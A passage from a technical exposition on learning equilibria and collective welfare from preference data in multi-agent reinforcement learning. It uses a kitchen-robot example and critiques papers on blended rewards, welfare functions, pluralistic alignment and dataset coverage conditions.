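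A moderate λ therefore doesn't produce moderate cooperation from everybody. An engineer who sets λ to 0.6 because she cares about both owners may get the most unequal outcome in the table, with 5 for one cook and 0 for the other. The total rises from 2 to 5, but the cook who cleans is worse off than in the dirty kitchen.

### Would the agents still want to deviate?

With λ = 0.9, neither robot can increase its blended reward by leaving the mess, but an owner who still receives the original reward can gain 2 by reprogramming their robot to leave it. Blending removes the incentive to deviate only if the owners receive the blended reward. They could arrange this with a contract in which both pay a fraction λ of their robots' earnings into a common pot and split the pot equally. The formula above then gives each owner's income, and neither gains by defecting if more than 80% is pooled. Such a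 contract works only if the rewards are in a form that people can transfer, such as money, and fitted rewards are in log-odds, which people can't transfer.

Another approach is to maximise a measure of collective welfare and ignore incentives. In the worktop example, the total reward is highest when both robots clean, but either owner would then gain 2 by deviating alone. That incentive doesn't matter if one restaurant owns both robots and nobody else can change their programs.

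The engineer can also choose the equilibrium with the highest welfare. No owner then wants to deviate, if she has found an exact equilibrium of the true rewards. How much welfare she gives up depends on the game. At the stove and the sink, both splits of the work are equilibria and have the highest total in the table, so she gives up nothing. With the worktop, she has to choose the only equilibrium.

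| Approach to the worktop | Behaviour | Total reward | Nash gap on the cooks' own rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, λ = 0.2 | Neither cleans | 2 | 0 |
| Blend, λ = 0.6 (unequal equilibrium) | One cleans | 5 | 1 |
| Blend, λ = 0.9 | Both clean | 6 | 4 |
| Maximise the total | Both clean | 6 | 4 |
| Choose the best equilibrium | Neither cleans | 2 | 0 |

If the Nash gap were computed with the blended rewards, it would be 0 for all three blends. A reported Nash gap therefore means little unless the reader knows which rewards were used to compute it.

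### Welfare functions

Maximising welfare and choosing among equilibria both require a rule for combining the agents' values into one number. Let $v_1, \dots, v_M$ be positive values for $M$ people or agents. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use a standard family of rules with one parameter:

$$W_\alpha(v) = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

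With α = 1, this is the average, or utilitarian welfare. As α approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, $(v_1 v_2 \cdots v_M)^{1/M}$, or Nash welfare. This is a different concept from Nash equilibrium, which concerns whether anyone wants to deviate. Lowering α gives more weight to the worst-off, and as α goes to minus infinity, only the smallest value counts, which gives egalitarian or max-min welfare.

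Leximin refines the max-min rule by comparing the worst-off agents first, then the next worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. Max-min welfare is 2 for both (2, 5) and (2, 3), but leximin ranks (2, 5) higher.

These rules can separate the stove-and-sink equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Cooks' values | Average | Geometric mean | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed split | 4 and 2 | 3 | 2.83 | 2 |
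| A coin decides the split | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Each randomises independently | 1.6 and 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Independent randomising ranks last under every rule. The average is the same for a fixed split and the coin, but Nash and max-min welfare are higher for the coin. This advantage exists only before the toss, because in any single shift one cook gets 4 and the other gets 2. Someone who assessed fairness shift by shift would therefore see no difference between the coin and the fixed split.

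### Comparing one agent's reward with another's

The table treats one unit of reward as worth the same to both cooks. Preference labels don't establish this, because labels from a more consistent judge produce larger fitted rewards. Scaling up one cook's rewards leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but it can change which outcome has the highest welfare.

In the worktop example, suppose the first cook's judge is twice as steady, so that her fitted rewards are 6, 0, 10 and 2 instead of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The fitted total is 6 + 3 = 9 when both cooks clean and 10 + 0 = 10 when only the second cook cleans. The utilitarian optimum now has the second cook cleaning up after the first, although neither cook's wishes have changed. Blending also fails, because no λ makes mutual cleaning an equilibrium. Even at λ = 1, when the second cook cleans, the first cook's blended reward is 5 if she leaves the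 mess and 4.5 if she cleans.

When one agent's fitted rewards are on a larger scale, the welfare function determines which way the result is distorted. In the stove and sink example, suppose a weighted coin sends the first cook to the stove and the second to the sink with probability $q$, and otherwise swaps them. Every value of $q$ gives an equilibrium, because both outcomes of the toss are equilibria. The cooks' values are $2 + 2q$ and $4 - 2q$, so the total is 6 whatever $q$ is. Now suppose the first cook's fitted rewards double because her judge made fewer mistakes. Her value becomes $4 + 4q$ and the total becomes $8 + 2q$, which is highest at $q = 1$, so maximizing the total gives her the stove in every shift. Under the max-min rule, the larger rewards make her appear well off. The smaller value is then always the second cook's, $4 - 2q$, which is highest at $q = 0$, so the first cook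 never gets the stove.

Nash welfare avoids the problem of scale, because doubling one value doubles the product for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the product also depends on where zero is, and comparisons leave that open. The usual solution is to measure each agent's value from a disagreement point $d_i$, the value it would get if the agents reached no agreement, and to maximise

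$$(v_1 - d_1)(v_2 - d_2)$$

over outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point. An arbitrary constant in an agent's reward cancels in the subtraction, and its scale multiplies the whole product. If the cooks would otherwise crowd round the stove, the disagreement point is (1, 1) and the product is highest at $q = 1/2$, however steady either judge is.

| How often the first cook gets the stove | Equally steady judges | First cook's judge twice as steady |
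|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Any share | Always |
| Highest minimum | Half the time | Never |
| Highest Nash product, measured from (1, 1) | Half the time | Half the time |

The best share depends heavily on the disagreement point, though. In this game, that share is $q = (2 + d_1 - d_2)/4$. If the first cook has an alternative worth 2 to her and the second cook still has 1, she gets the stove three-quarters of the time. Someone must therefore establish what would happen without an agreement, and the dataset must contain comparisons that connect this outcome to the others. Whether a better alternative should entitle a cook to a larger share is a moral question.

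Another option is to rescale each agent's reward to run from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best. This removes the effect of a judge's consistency, provided the judge is equally consistent throughout. It also gives a cook who hardly cares where she works the same weight as one who cares a lot. That may be a reasonable rule for sharing a kitchen, but we cannot tell from the labels whether it is right.

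### Several people's views of one policy

The question of weights also arises when the learner must train one policy for several people, each with their own preferences. Zhong and colleagues study this problem using fixed data in which each comparison is labeled with a party, which may be a person or a group.

Zhong and colleagues' motivating example has three options. Half the population values A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If the data don't record which party made each comparison, the comparisons split evenly for every pair, so a single fitted reward cannot identify B as the compromise. With that information, a learner can fit a separate reward for each half, and both Nash and max-min welfare select B. The utilitarian average is ½ for all three options, so identifying the parties helps only with a suitable welfare function. A coin toss between A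 and C would also give each half ½ on average, but Zhong and colleagues consider only deterministic policies in this part of their theory.

They assume the Bradley–Terry model and a reward for each party that is linear in $d$ known features. They also assume that the parties differ along only $r$ shared directions, with $r$ much smaller than $d$, so that one party's labels help to estimate another's reward. The algorithm fits all the rewards together and finds the range of rewards that the data leave plausible for each party. It then values every policy at the least favourable rewards in those ranges and returns the one with the highest welfare. With $n$ comparisons from each of $M$ parties, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, its true welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

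$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

The coefficient $C^*$ is large when the data contain little information about the behaviour of the best policy. The bound has the same form for utilitarian, Nash and max-min welfare, so within this model the choice between them needn't depend on the amount of data. For Nash welfare, the policy is also approximately Pareto efficient, meaning no other policy could give one party a sizeable proportional gain without making another worse off. The bound for Pareto efficiency is looser by a factor of $M$.

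Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, varying the minimum number of comparisons per party from 150 to 3,000. At every sample size, the method lost less Nash welfare than fitting each party separately or fitting one pooled reward. The pooled versions still lost substantial welfare with the most data, as expected when one reward represents three conflicting groups. The simulated parties follow the model the theory assumes, so the test provides little evidence about how the method would work with real people.

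The guarantee also depends on a constant $C_0$, which the model adds to every party's reward to keep all values positive. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it cancels from every comparison but can change which policy has the highest welfare. The reason is clear with two parties:

$$(C_0 + v_1)(C_0 + v_2) = C_0^2 + C_0(v_1 + v_2) + v_1 v_2$$

As $C_0$ grows, the total $v_1 + v_2$ matters more and the product $v_1 v_2$ matters less. Suppose one policy gives the parties 1 and 6, and another gives them 2 and 4. With $C_0 = 0$, the values of $(v_1 + C_0)(v_2 + C_0)$ are 6 and 8, so the second policy wins. With $C_0 = 10$, they are 176 and 168, so the first policy wins, which also has the larger total. A large constant therefore makes Nash welfare behave like utilitarian welfare. It also brings back the problem of scale, because a steadier judge changes $v_1$ but not $C_0$.

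Their second method, for preferences that no reward function fits, limits this influence. It averages the judges' margins, where a margin is the chance of preferring one option minus the chance of preferring the other, and looks for a mixture of options that no rival beats on average. A steadier judge still counts for more, but no judge's margin can exceed 1. For example, if the true rewards differ by 1, doubling a judge's steadiness raises the margin from 0.46 to 0.76.

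None of this theory concerns incentives between agents, since the parties only express views about a policy that somebody else runs. The engineer could treat the owners as two parties and the plan for both robots as the single policy. On the worktop, with equally steady judges, she would get a clean kitchen, but each owner would gain 2 by reprogramming their robot. The bound limits the plan's welfare loss but not its Nash gap. Because the method needs no information about deviations, it can also manage with less data than an equilibrium requires.

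### When individual preferences serve a common goal

MAGPIE, the method with a separate expert for each agent, seems to avoid the choice between individual and collective goals. Mu and colleagues claim that improving each agent according to its own expert's preferences leads to a Nash equilibrium. Their first theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. Each agent has a well-defined preference over any two segments of equal length, and these preferences are transitive and stable over time.
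2. An expert can report them.
3. The task has a true global reward, which cannot be arbitrarily large.
4. When one agent changes its policy and the rest keep theirs, its expert prefers the resulting segment exactly when the change raises the expected global return.

The proof relies mostly on the fourth assumption, which makes the global return an ordinal potential, a single number that goes up whenever an agent makes a change that it prefers. The algorithm takes the agents in turn, tries alternative policies for each, and keeps any that the agent's expert prefers. Every accepted change raises the global return, so the algorithm never revisits an earlier joint policy. Because there are finitely many policies, it must eventually stop, and at that point no agent can raise the global return by changing only its own policy. Mu and colleagues describe the procedure as conceptual, because the proof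 requires infinitely long segments and an expert's answer for every candidate policy.

The resulting equilibrium can be poor even for a team. If both cooks start with the old, less profitable menu from the earlier example, the algorithm stops immediately because neither expert would approve of one cook switching alone.

In their experiments, Mu and colleagues fit a reward for each agent, add the rewards up, and train a team on the sum. A second theorem covers this version, with three more assumptions. Each expert's preferences must come from a local reward, and the global reward must be a function of the local ones. Finally, when a change raises one agent's local return, the others must together lose less than that agent gains. Under all seven assumptions, any joint policy that maximises the sum is a Nash equilibrium for the global reward.

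The worktop example shows how this link can fail. When both cooks clean and one stops, he gains 2 and his colleague loses 3, which violates the last assumption. Their total is highest when both clean, but that is not an equilibrium. If the global reward is the cooks' total, the fourth assumption also fails, because leaving the mess is better for the cook but lowers the total. Another global reward could satisfy the assumption, but only if it rose every time a cook stopped cleaning. That reward would be highest when neither cook cleaned, so no restaurant would want it as its objective.

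Mu and colleagues argue that the fourth assumption follows if the global reward increases with every local reward. The worktop example is a counterexample, because the total reward increases with each cook's reward but the assumption still fails. They consider how a policy change affects the local reward of the agent that makes it, but not how it affects the other agents' rewards, so the last assumption has to account for that effect.

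The link can fail in a real team too. In one of Mu and colleagues' test tasks, a simulated mobile phone production line, three agents set the speed of successive stages, and each stage passes its output to the next one's buffer. An expert who judged the first stage only by its throughput would approve of overfilling the second stage's buffer. To discourage this, Mu and colleagues add a penalty to the reward fitting whenever the segment that an agent's expert prefers has the lower estimated total. This seems a sensible correction to a narrow expert in a team, but it would be harmful if the agents had different owners, because it would push the fitted rewards towards hiding a real conflict.

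Adding up the rewards also assumes that the experts are equally consistent. The error bound for the practical version uses one common scale for all agents' fitted rewards. If the scales differed, the sum would favour agents with more consistent experts. Even with a common scale, the bound is loose. With $n$ agents, a discount factor γ and an error of at most $\epsilon_r$ in each agent's reward at any step, an agent can gain up to $2n\epsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$ by deviating. With three agents and the paper's setting of γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 per step allows a gain of up to 0.6.

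MAGPIE learns online rather than from fixed data. Its agents act in the environment throughout training, for one to three million steps, and the experts repeatedly label new segments of the agents' own play, 300 pairs per agent at a time. In the experiments, the experts are scripts that score things like distance to a target. On three small benchmark tasks, the agents' returns came close to those of the same learner trained on the true reward. The agents share a goal in every task, so the results support using MAGPIE to train teams from separate experts' judgements, but they don't show whether it finds equilibria between agents whose interests conflict.

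### Steering towards better equilibria

Choosing an equilibrium by its welfare requires a way to search among equilibria. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) searches among correlated equilibria, in which no agent gains by disobeying its instruction even after seeing it. This condition is stricter than the one for a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Their version of the game of chicken shows how a shared signal can raise the total payoff. If both drivers yield, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one yields, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. The best Nash equilibria have one driver yielding, for a total of 5. Suppose instead that "both yield", "only the first yields" or "only the second yields" is drawn with equal probability, and each driver is told only their own part. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or go,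 and expects 2 from either action. A driver told to go knows that the other will yield, and gets 4 by going but only 3 by yielding. Neither gains by disobeying, and the average total is 16/3, or about 5.33. If both always yielded, the total would be 6, but either driver could gain 1 by going instead.

The training method maximises the sum of the agents' values, with a penalty intended to keep each agent's regret below a tolerance. Regret is the estimated gain from replacing the chosen action with another. If an agent's regret exceeds the tolerance, the penalty grows until the policy changes. The separate limit for each agent is meant to prevent solutions in which one agent bears most of the loss.

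Lee and colleagues also tested the method on a 25-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the worktop, and report that it reached mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium in a single round. With exact regrets on the one-round payoffs, their tolerance of 0.15 would let two independent agents cooperate only about 13% of the time. So either the agents react to earlier rounds, which can make cooperation worthwhile, or the trained network underestimates the regret or fails to keep it within the tolerance. The plotted policies do not show which explanation is correct.

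In Harvest, a game in which apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many, the method earned an average reward of 134 apples. The strongest baseline, a standard method called MAPPO, earned 117 but divided them more equally. In a game of tag, the method's regret was much more evenly spread than MAPPO's, but its mean reward was only 12.6, compared with 227.7 for MAPPO. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one values stability. The regret figures are the method's own estimates.

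Lee and colleagues' method learns from numerical rewards and interaction with the environment, not from human comparisons. If its rewards were fitted to such comparisons, differences in their scale would make an agent with a consistent judge count for more in the sum and reach the regret limit sooner.

Members of a cooperative team should sometimes pursue different mixtures of objectives, as a two-agent example in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows. Each agent chooses the average position of its action on a line. The team reward is highest when the first agent is at ½ and the second is at −½. Each agent also has two auxiliary objectives, one pulling it towards +1 and the other towards −1, and it maximises the team reward plus a weighted average of these two objectives.

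If both agents use the same weights, the best choice is an even split. Each agent is then pulled towards 0, and at equilibrium they stand at ¼ and −¼, with a team return of −25/16. If the first agent instead has weights of ¾ and ¼ and the second has ¼ and ¾, the equilibrium moves to ½ and −½. The return rises to −24/16, which is 1/16 higher than the best shared weights achieve. Swapping the two agents' weights puts both at 0 with a return of −28/16, which is worse than the even split, so agent-specific weights help only if each agent gets the right set.

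In the example, two agents that maximised the team reward alone would also reach ½ and −½, so the agent-specific weights only cancel a distortion that the auxiliary objectives introduced. Wang and colleagues use auxiliary objectives because real team rewards are often sparse, such as a single point for winning, and agents learn slowly from sparse rewards. In their simulated tasks, learned agent-specific weights matched or beat the baselines on most measures, over three training runs each. In a test with two agents and two landmarks, the agents learned to favour different landmarks and succeeded every time, while the best baseline succeeded 80% of the time.

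In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026), a person fixes the team's trade-off between objectives, such as finishing a task and saving energy, while each agent learns its own weights for these objectives. The algorithm adjusts each agent's weights according to whether they improve the team's later results on the fixed trade-off. On four tasks, the average result over different trade-offs was less than 1% higher than for a similar method without learned weights.

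In both of these papers, "preference" means a set of weights on objectives. The agents learn from numerical rewards while acting in the environment, not from human comparisons of recordings. To use either method with a preference dataset, an engineer would first need to fit a reward for every objective, and a person would still have to decide what the team as a whole should optimize.

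## Checking whether the data can identify an equilibrium

To aim for an equilibrium, the engineer needs evidence about what each owner could gain by deviating. Recordings of skilled, well-coordinated shifts may contain very little of it, because skilled cooks rarely try the alternatives. No method of fitting rewards can supply the missing evidence, so it makes sense to check the recordings for it before fitting rewards.

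### Three kinds of coverage

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, set out three conditions on a dataset for games with numerical rewards, and Zhang and colleagues adapted them to preferences. A dataset covers a joint policy if every combination of state and joint action that can arise under the policy also has a positive chance of appearing in the data. The conditions, from weakest to strongest, are:

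- **Single-policy coverage:** the data cover the equilibrium.
- **Unilateral coverage:** the data cover the equilibrium and also every joint policy in which one agent does something else while the others keep to the equilibrium.
- **Uniform coverage:** the data cover every joint policy.

Suppose the equilibrium has the first cook at the stove and the second at the sink. Single-policy coverage requires recordings of that split. Unilateral coverage also requires shifts with both cooks at the stove, which show what happens if the second cook leaves the sink, and shifts with both at the sink, which show what happens if the first leaves the stove. Uniform coverage requires all of these and the opposite split.

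For a single agent, single-policy coverage is enough. A pessimistic learner gives low values to behaviour with few records, and it can safely avoid that behaviour because nobody else will use it. In a game, an agent's owner might switch to the behaviour that the learner avoided.

### Why there are two information matrices

Checking only that a joint action has a positive chance of appearing is a crude test, because a dataset may contain that action only once. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much information the data contain. They describe each combination of state and joint action by a known vector of $d$ features, $\psi(s,\mathbf{a})$, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. In the simplest case, every combination has its own feature, which is 1 for that combination and 0 for all others.

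The reward matrix adds up differences between compared episodes:

$$\Sigma^{r}_{\mathcal D} = \lambda I + \sum_{(\tau,\tau')\in\mathcal D}\big(\psi(\tau)-\psi(\tau')\big)\big(\psi(\tau)-\psi(\tau')\big)^{\top}$$

Here $\psi(\tau)$ strings together the features of all the steps in an episode, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The transition matrix for step $h$ adds up the episodes themselves. With $\psi_h(\tau)$ for the features of step $h$ in episode $\tau$, and a sum that runs over both episodes of every pair, it is

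$$\Sigma^{\mathbb P}_{\mathcal D,h} = \lambda I + \sum_{\tau\in\mathcal D}\psi_h(\tau)\,\psi_h(\tau)^{\top}$$

The matrices differ because a label depends only on the difference in total reward between two episodes, so anything the episodes share cancels out. Transitions can be estimated without comparing episodes, because each recorded step includes the state that followed the joint action. If judges compared 500 pairs of crowded shifts in which the cooks did the same things, the engineer would have 1,000 observations of what happens at a crowded stove but no information about its reward.

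The uncertainty of a joint policy combines both kinds of information:

$$U_{\mathcal D}(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big\|\overline\psi_h(s_h,\mathbf a_h)\big\|_{[\Sigma^{r}_{\mathcal D}]^{-1}}+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big\|\psi(s_h,\mathbf a_h)\big\|_{[\Sigma^{\mathbb P}_{\mathcal D,h}]^{-1}}\Big]$$

The notation $\|x\|_{M^{-1}}$ means $\sqrt{x^{\top}M^{-1}x}$, which is small when the data contain a lot of information in the direction $x$. The vector $\overline\psi_h$ holds the features of step $h$, with zeros for the other steps. In the simplest case, a combination that appears $n$ times has a transition uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$, so with $\lambda=1$, 99 appearances reduce it to 0.1.

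For an equilibrium $\pi^*$, the three kinds of coverage now become three quantities that should be small:

| Coverage | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Single-policy | $U_{\mathcal D}(\pi^*)$ |
| Unilateral | $\max_{i,\pi_i} U_{\mathcal D}(\pi_i,\pi^*_{-i})$ |
| Uniform | $\max_{\pi} U_{\mathcal D}(\pi)$ |

The reward part of this measure has a flaw. It asks how well the data determine the reward of a step on its own, when labels determine only differences. Suppose judges compare two one-step episodes, $x$ and $y$, $n$ times. The squared uncertainty about the difference between their rewards is $2/(\lambda+2n)$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The squared uncertainty about the reward of $x$ alone is

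$$\frac{1}{2(\lambda+2n)}+\frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

and the last term never shrinks. With $\lambda=1$, the value in Zhang and colleagues' main theorem, the uncertainty stays above 0.7 however many labels the judges supply. A natural repair is to measure each step's reward relative to a fixed reference step. Nothing is lost by this, because the Nash gap also depends only on differences.

### Two games with identical data

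Zhang and colleagues use two small games to show that single-policy coverage is not enough. In both games, the row player tries to maximise the number in the table and the column player tries to minimise it.

| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Down | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In Game 1, Up is better for the row player and Left is better for the column player, whatever the other player does, so the equilibrium is Up and Left. In Game 2 both orderings are reversed, so the equilibrium is Down and Right.

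The dataset contains only these two cells, Up–Left and Down–Right, in equal numbers, so it covers the equilibrium of either game. But both cells are worth 0.5 in both games, so the difference in reward is zero for each player. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every label is then equally likely to go either way, and the data have the same distribution whichever game generated them.

Suppose an algorithm returns a policy that plays Up with probability $p$ and Left with probability $q$. In Game 1, Up pays the row player 0.5 more than Down, so switching to Up for good gains $0.5(1-p)$. The column player gains $0.5(1-q)$ by switching to Left. In Game 2, the row player gains $0.5p$ by always playing Down, and the column player gains $0.5q$ by always playing Right. The Nash gaps are

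$$\text{Game 1: } 1-\frac{p+q}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{Game 2: } \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The gaps in the two games sum to 1 for every $p$ and $q$, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Setting $p+q=1$, for example by having both players toss a coin, gives the best guarantee, which is a gap of 0.5 in both games. Coordinating the players with a shared signal wouldn't help, because the advantage of the better action is 0.5 whatever the other player does.

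More labels don't help either, and numerical rewards wouldn't, since every recorded reward would be 0.5. A recording of Up–Right would help, because it gives the row player a reward of 1 in Game 1 and 0 in Game 2. If judges compared it with Up–Left on the row player's behalf, they would prefer Up–Right 62% of the time in Game 1 and 38% of the time in Game 2. The majority of 100 such labels would identify the right game about 99% of the time.

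That extra cell separates these two games, but it would not be enough in general. Cui and Du construct another pair of games in which the dataset contains three of the four cells:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Down | 0 in one game, 1 in the other | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is Up and Left if the unrecorded cell is worth 0, and Down and Right if it is worth 1. The data lack only one deviation from each equilibrium, yet no algorithm can guarantee a gap below 0.25 in both games.

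### How many joint actions unilateral coverage requires

Unilateral coverage is still a much weaker requirement than recording every combination of actions. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022) illustrates this with a zero-sum game in which each player has three actions and the equilibrium is the middle row and middle column. The five cells in that row and column are enough to verify the equilibrium. The four corners can have any values, because both players would have to change their actions to reach one.

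For $m$ agents with $A$ actions each, a game with one state and an equilibrium without randomisation requires

$$1+m(A-1)$$

joint actions, one for the equilibrium and one for each change that a single agent could make. With 5 agents and 4 actions this is 16, whereas uniform coverage requires $4^5=1{,}024$.

The data must cover more joint actions if the equilibrium is not deterministic. If each of the $m$ agents randomises over $k$ of its $A$ actions, the data must include every combination of those actions, and every combination in which one agent deviates to another action. This makes $k^m+m(A-k)k^{m-1}$ joint actions. For 5 agents with 4 actions each, the number rises from 16 to 192 when each agent randomises over two actions, and to all 1,024 when each randomises over four. In the kitchen example, the equilibrium in which each cook independently goes to the stove 80% of the time requires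 data on all four cells.

Longer games also need data that cover more situations, because a deviation can take the agents to new states. For example, if one cook abandons the sink early in the shift, the plates run out. The data must then cover each of his options in a kitchen without plates while the other cook follows the equilibrium.

### Is unilateral coverage necessary?

Zhang and colleagues list a "necessary and sufficient" coverage condition among their contributions, but their theorems do not prove that the condition is necessary. One theorem uses the two games above to show that single-policy coverage is too weak. The other gives an upper bound on an algorithm's Nash gap that depends on the uncertainty of unilateral deviations. Neither rules out that a condition of intermediate strength would suffice.

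The argument for necessity is in an informal passage after the proofs. Anyone with numerical rewards can use them to generate Bradley–Terry labels, so an algorithm that finds equilibria from labels could also find them from rewards. A dataset that is inadequate with rewards must therefore be inadequate with labels. This reasoning is sound, and it extends Cui and Du's result to labels, since their two games give the same label probabilities on the three recorded cells.

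Cui and Du's result, however, concerns the worst case. No coverage condition weaker than theirs guarantees success in every game that satisfies it. They note in a footnote that there could be other minimal conditions, neither weaker nor stronger than theirs.

A dataset can identify an equilibrium without unilateral coverage. Suppose the rewards in a one-step game are known to lie between 0 and 1, and the labels show that both cooks value one joint action exactly 1 more than another in which both act differently. The preferred joint action must then give each cook the maximum reward of 1, so neither could gain by deviating. That makes it an equilibrium, even though the data contain no unilateral deviation from it. Unilateral coverage is still worth aiming for when planning a dataset, but a dataset without it is not necessarily useless.

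The sufficiency theorem needs the repair described above. Its bound is proportional to uncertainties that include the part that never shrinks, so as written the bound does not approach zero with more data. If rewards are measured relative to a reference, the idea that a learner with enough data on every deviation can bound the gain from each one still looks right. The counterexample to single-policy coverage doesn't need the repair, because it follows directly from the payoffs.

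### Experiments with different mixtures of data

Zhang and colleagues also tested how a dataset's composition affects the policies that agents learn from it. They recorded four kinds of play. In expert play, every agent had trained until its performance stopped improving. In novice play, every agent came from an earlier stage of training. One-novice play combined one novice with experts, and in random play every agent chose its actions uniformly at random.

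They mixed these recordings in four ratios, keeping the total at 38,400 episodes for three small movement tasks and 960 for Overcooked. They used ten comparisons per episode, all with simulated labels. The scores below come from their main learning method, and higher is better.

| Dataset | Expert : one-novice : novice : random | Overcooked | Reference | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | 238.9 | −18.9 | −21.2 |
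| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | 221.8 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | 35.3 | −18.8 | −21.0 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | 3.4 | −29.0 | −21.0 |

The largest effect is in Overcooked, where replacing a quarter of the data with one-novice play raised the score from 35.3 to 221.8. Results with Mix-Expert data varied widely between runs (±55.2), so some runs must have learned far more than others. A second learning method, adapted from the single-agent algorithm BCQ, gave nearly the same pattern, with scores of 239.3, 215.0, 50.3 and 1.1. A third, adapted from the single-agent algorithm IQL, scored 16.6 with the most diverse data and zero with the rest.

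In Reference, two agents must each reach a landmark that only the other agent knows. Expert recordings alone gave a poor result, but adding random play fixed it, and adding one-novice play made no further difference. In Spread, where agents must occupy separate landmarks without colliding, the mixture hardly mattered. In Tag, three agents need precise movements to chase a fast opponent whose policy is fixed, and Zhang and colleagues report that the proportion of expert data mattered more than diversity.

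The evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that the experiments "confirm the theoretical necessity of unilateral coverage". Only the comparison between Mix-Unilateral and Mix-Expert isolates the effect of one-novice play, and it shows a large benefit in one task. A novice also tries only what a half-trained agent would do, whereas the theory requires the data to cover every possible deviation. And since the agents work as a team and the scores are returns rather than Nash gaps, the table doesn't show whether any agent could gain by deviating.

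Diversity may have helped for a simpler reason, by making the rewards easier to fit. In Reference, Zhang and colleagues standardized the fitted and true rewards before comparing them, so a mean squared error of 2 means no correlation. The error was 2.33 with expert data alone and between 1.09 and 1.19 with the other mixtures. Experts tend to follow fixed routines, so their data alone gives little evidence about which parts of the routine earn the reward. In Overcooked, however, the error was lowest with expert data alone, at 1.72, even though the resulting policy was the worst. Zhang and colleagues point out that the measure is unreliable there, because a model that rewards cooking a dish instead of serving it can produce nearly the same total reward and still have a large error at each step.

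The benefit of more varied data may also fade in larger teams. In a separate test on Spread with four agents, training on Mix-Unilateral data gave a return per agent of −31.1, compared with −50.8 for random movement. With seven agents, random movement did better, at −23.6 against −25.5. Learning can still be hard in larger teams even though the number of single-agent changes grows only in proportion to team size.

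### Auditing a dataset

An engineer can check coverage before fitting any rewards. In a small game, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a candidate joint policy, such as the usual division of work in the recordings.
2. For each agent and each alternative action, count the records in which that agent took the action while the others followed the candidate.
3. For each of these deviations, check that comparisons connect it to the candidate's own episodes, directly or through a chain, and that the labels are those of the agent who deviates.
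4. Look for the smallest count, because one missing deviation can hide a profitable change.

Theory supports the last step. In the three-action game above, the bound in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+n^*}$, where $n^*$ is the number of times the rarest of the five necessary cells appears in the data. If four cells appear 10,000 times each and the fifth appears 8 times, the bound is the same as if all five appeared 8 times.

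The third step can save a lot of labelling, because checking a deviation requires labels only from the deviating agent's judge. The game with 5 agents and 4 actions has 15 deviations, so it needs 15 kinds of label, compared with 75 if every agent's judge labelled every pair. Each kind must still be collected many times. When two options are close in value, the standard error of the estimated difference with $n$ independent labels is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 400 labels per deviation, or 6,000 for all 15.

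In a large environment, almost no exact state appears twice, so counting is no longer useful. An engineer could instead train a model to imitate the recorded behaviour and estimate how likely each action was in each state. Zhang and colleagues use such a model to keep their learned policies close to the data, and the same kind of model could flag rare deviations. Its estimates are least reliable in states unlike any in the recordings, and deviations often lead to such states.

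If recording is still under way, a researcher can ask for weaker or random play. Randomizing one agent at a time produces more examples of single-agent deviations than randomizing all of them. With 5 agents and 4 actions, if all the agents act at random, each joint action has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If one randomly chosen agent acts at random while the others follow the candidate equilibrium, each of the 15 single-agent deviations has a probability of 1 in 20. A thousand recordings would then contain about 50 examples of each deviation, instead of about one. Changing one agent at a time also helps in long tasks, because cooks who all act at random may never finish a dish, and their recordings would contain little about the later stages of a shift.

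### The equilibrium is unknown during the audit

Unilateral coverage is defined by deviations from an equilibrium, which the engineer doesn't know yet because she is collecting the data to find it. If she records single-agent changes to the cooks' usual routine and that routine isn't an equilibrium, many of the recordings may be of little use.

Random play by everyone is safer in this respect, because it eventually covers the deviations from every candidate. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* analyzes the case where both players choose uniformly among three actions. Each of the nine cells then makes up a ninth of the $K$ records, and the error bound still falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, although four of the cells are irrelevant. The engineer doesn't need to specify in advance which cells matter. The bound depends on whichever equilibrium the data cover best, but because that equilibrium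 is unknown, she can't use the bound to calculate how accurate her result will be.

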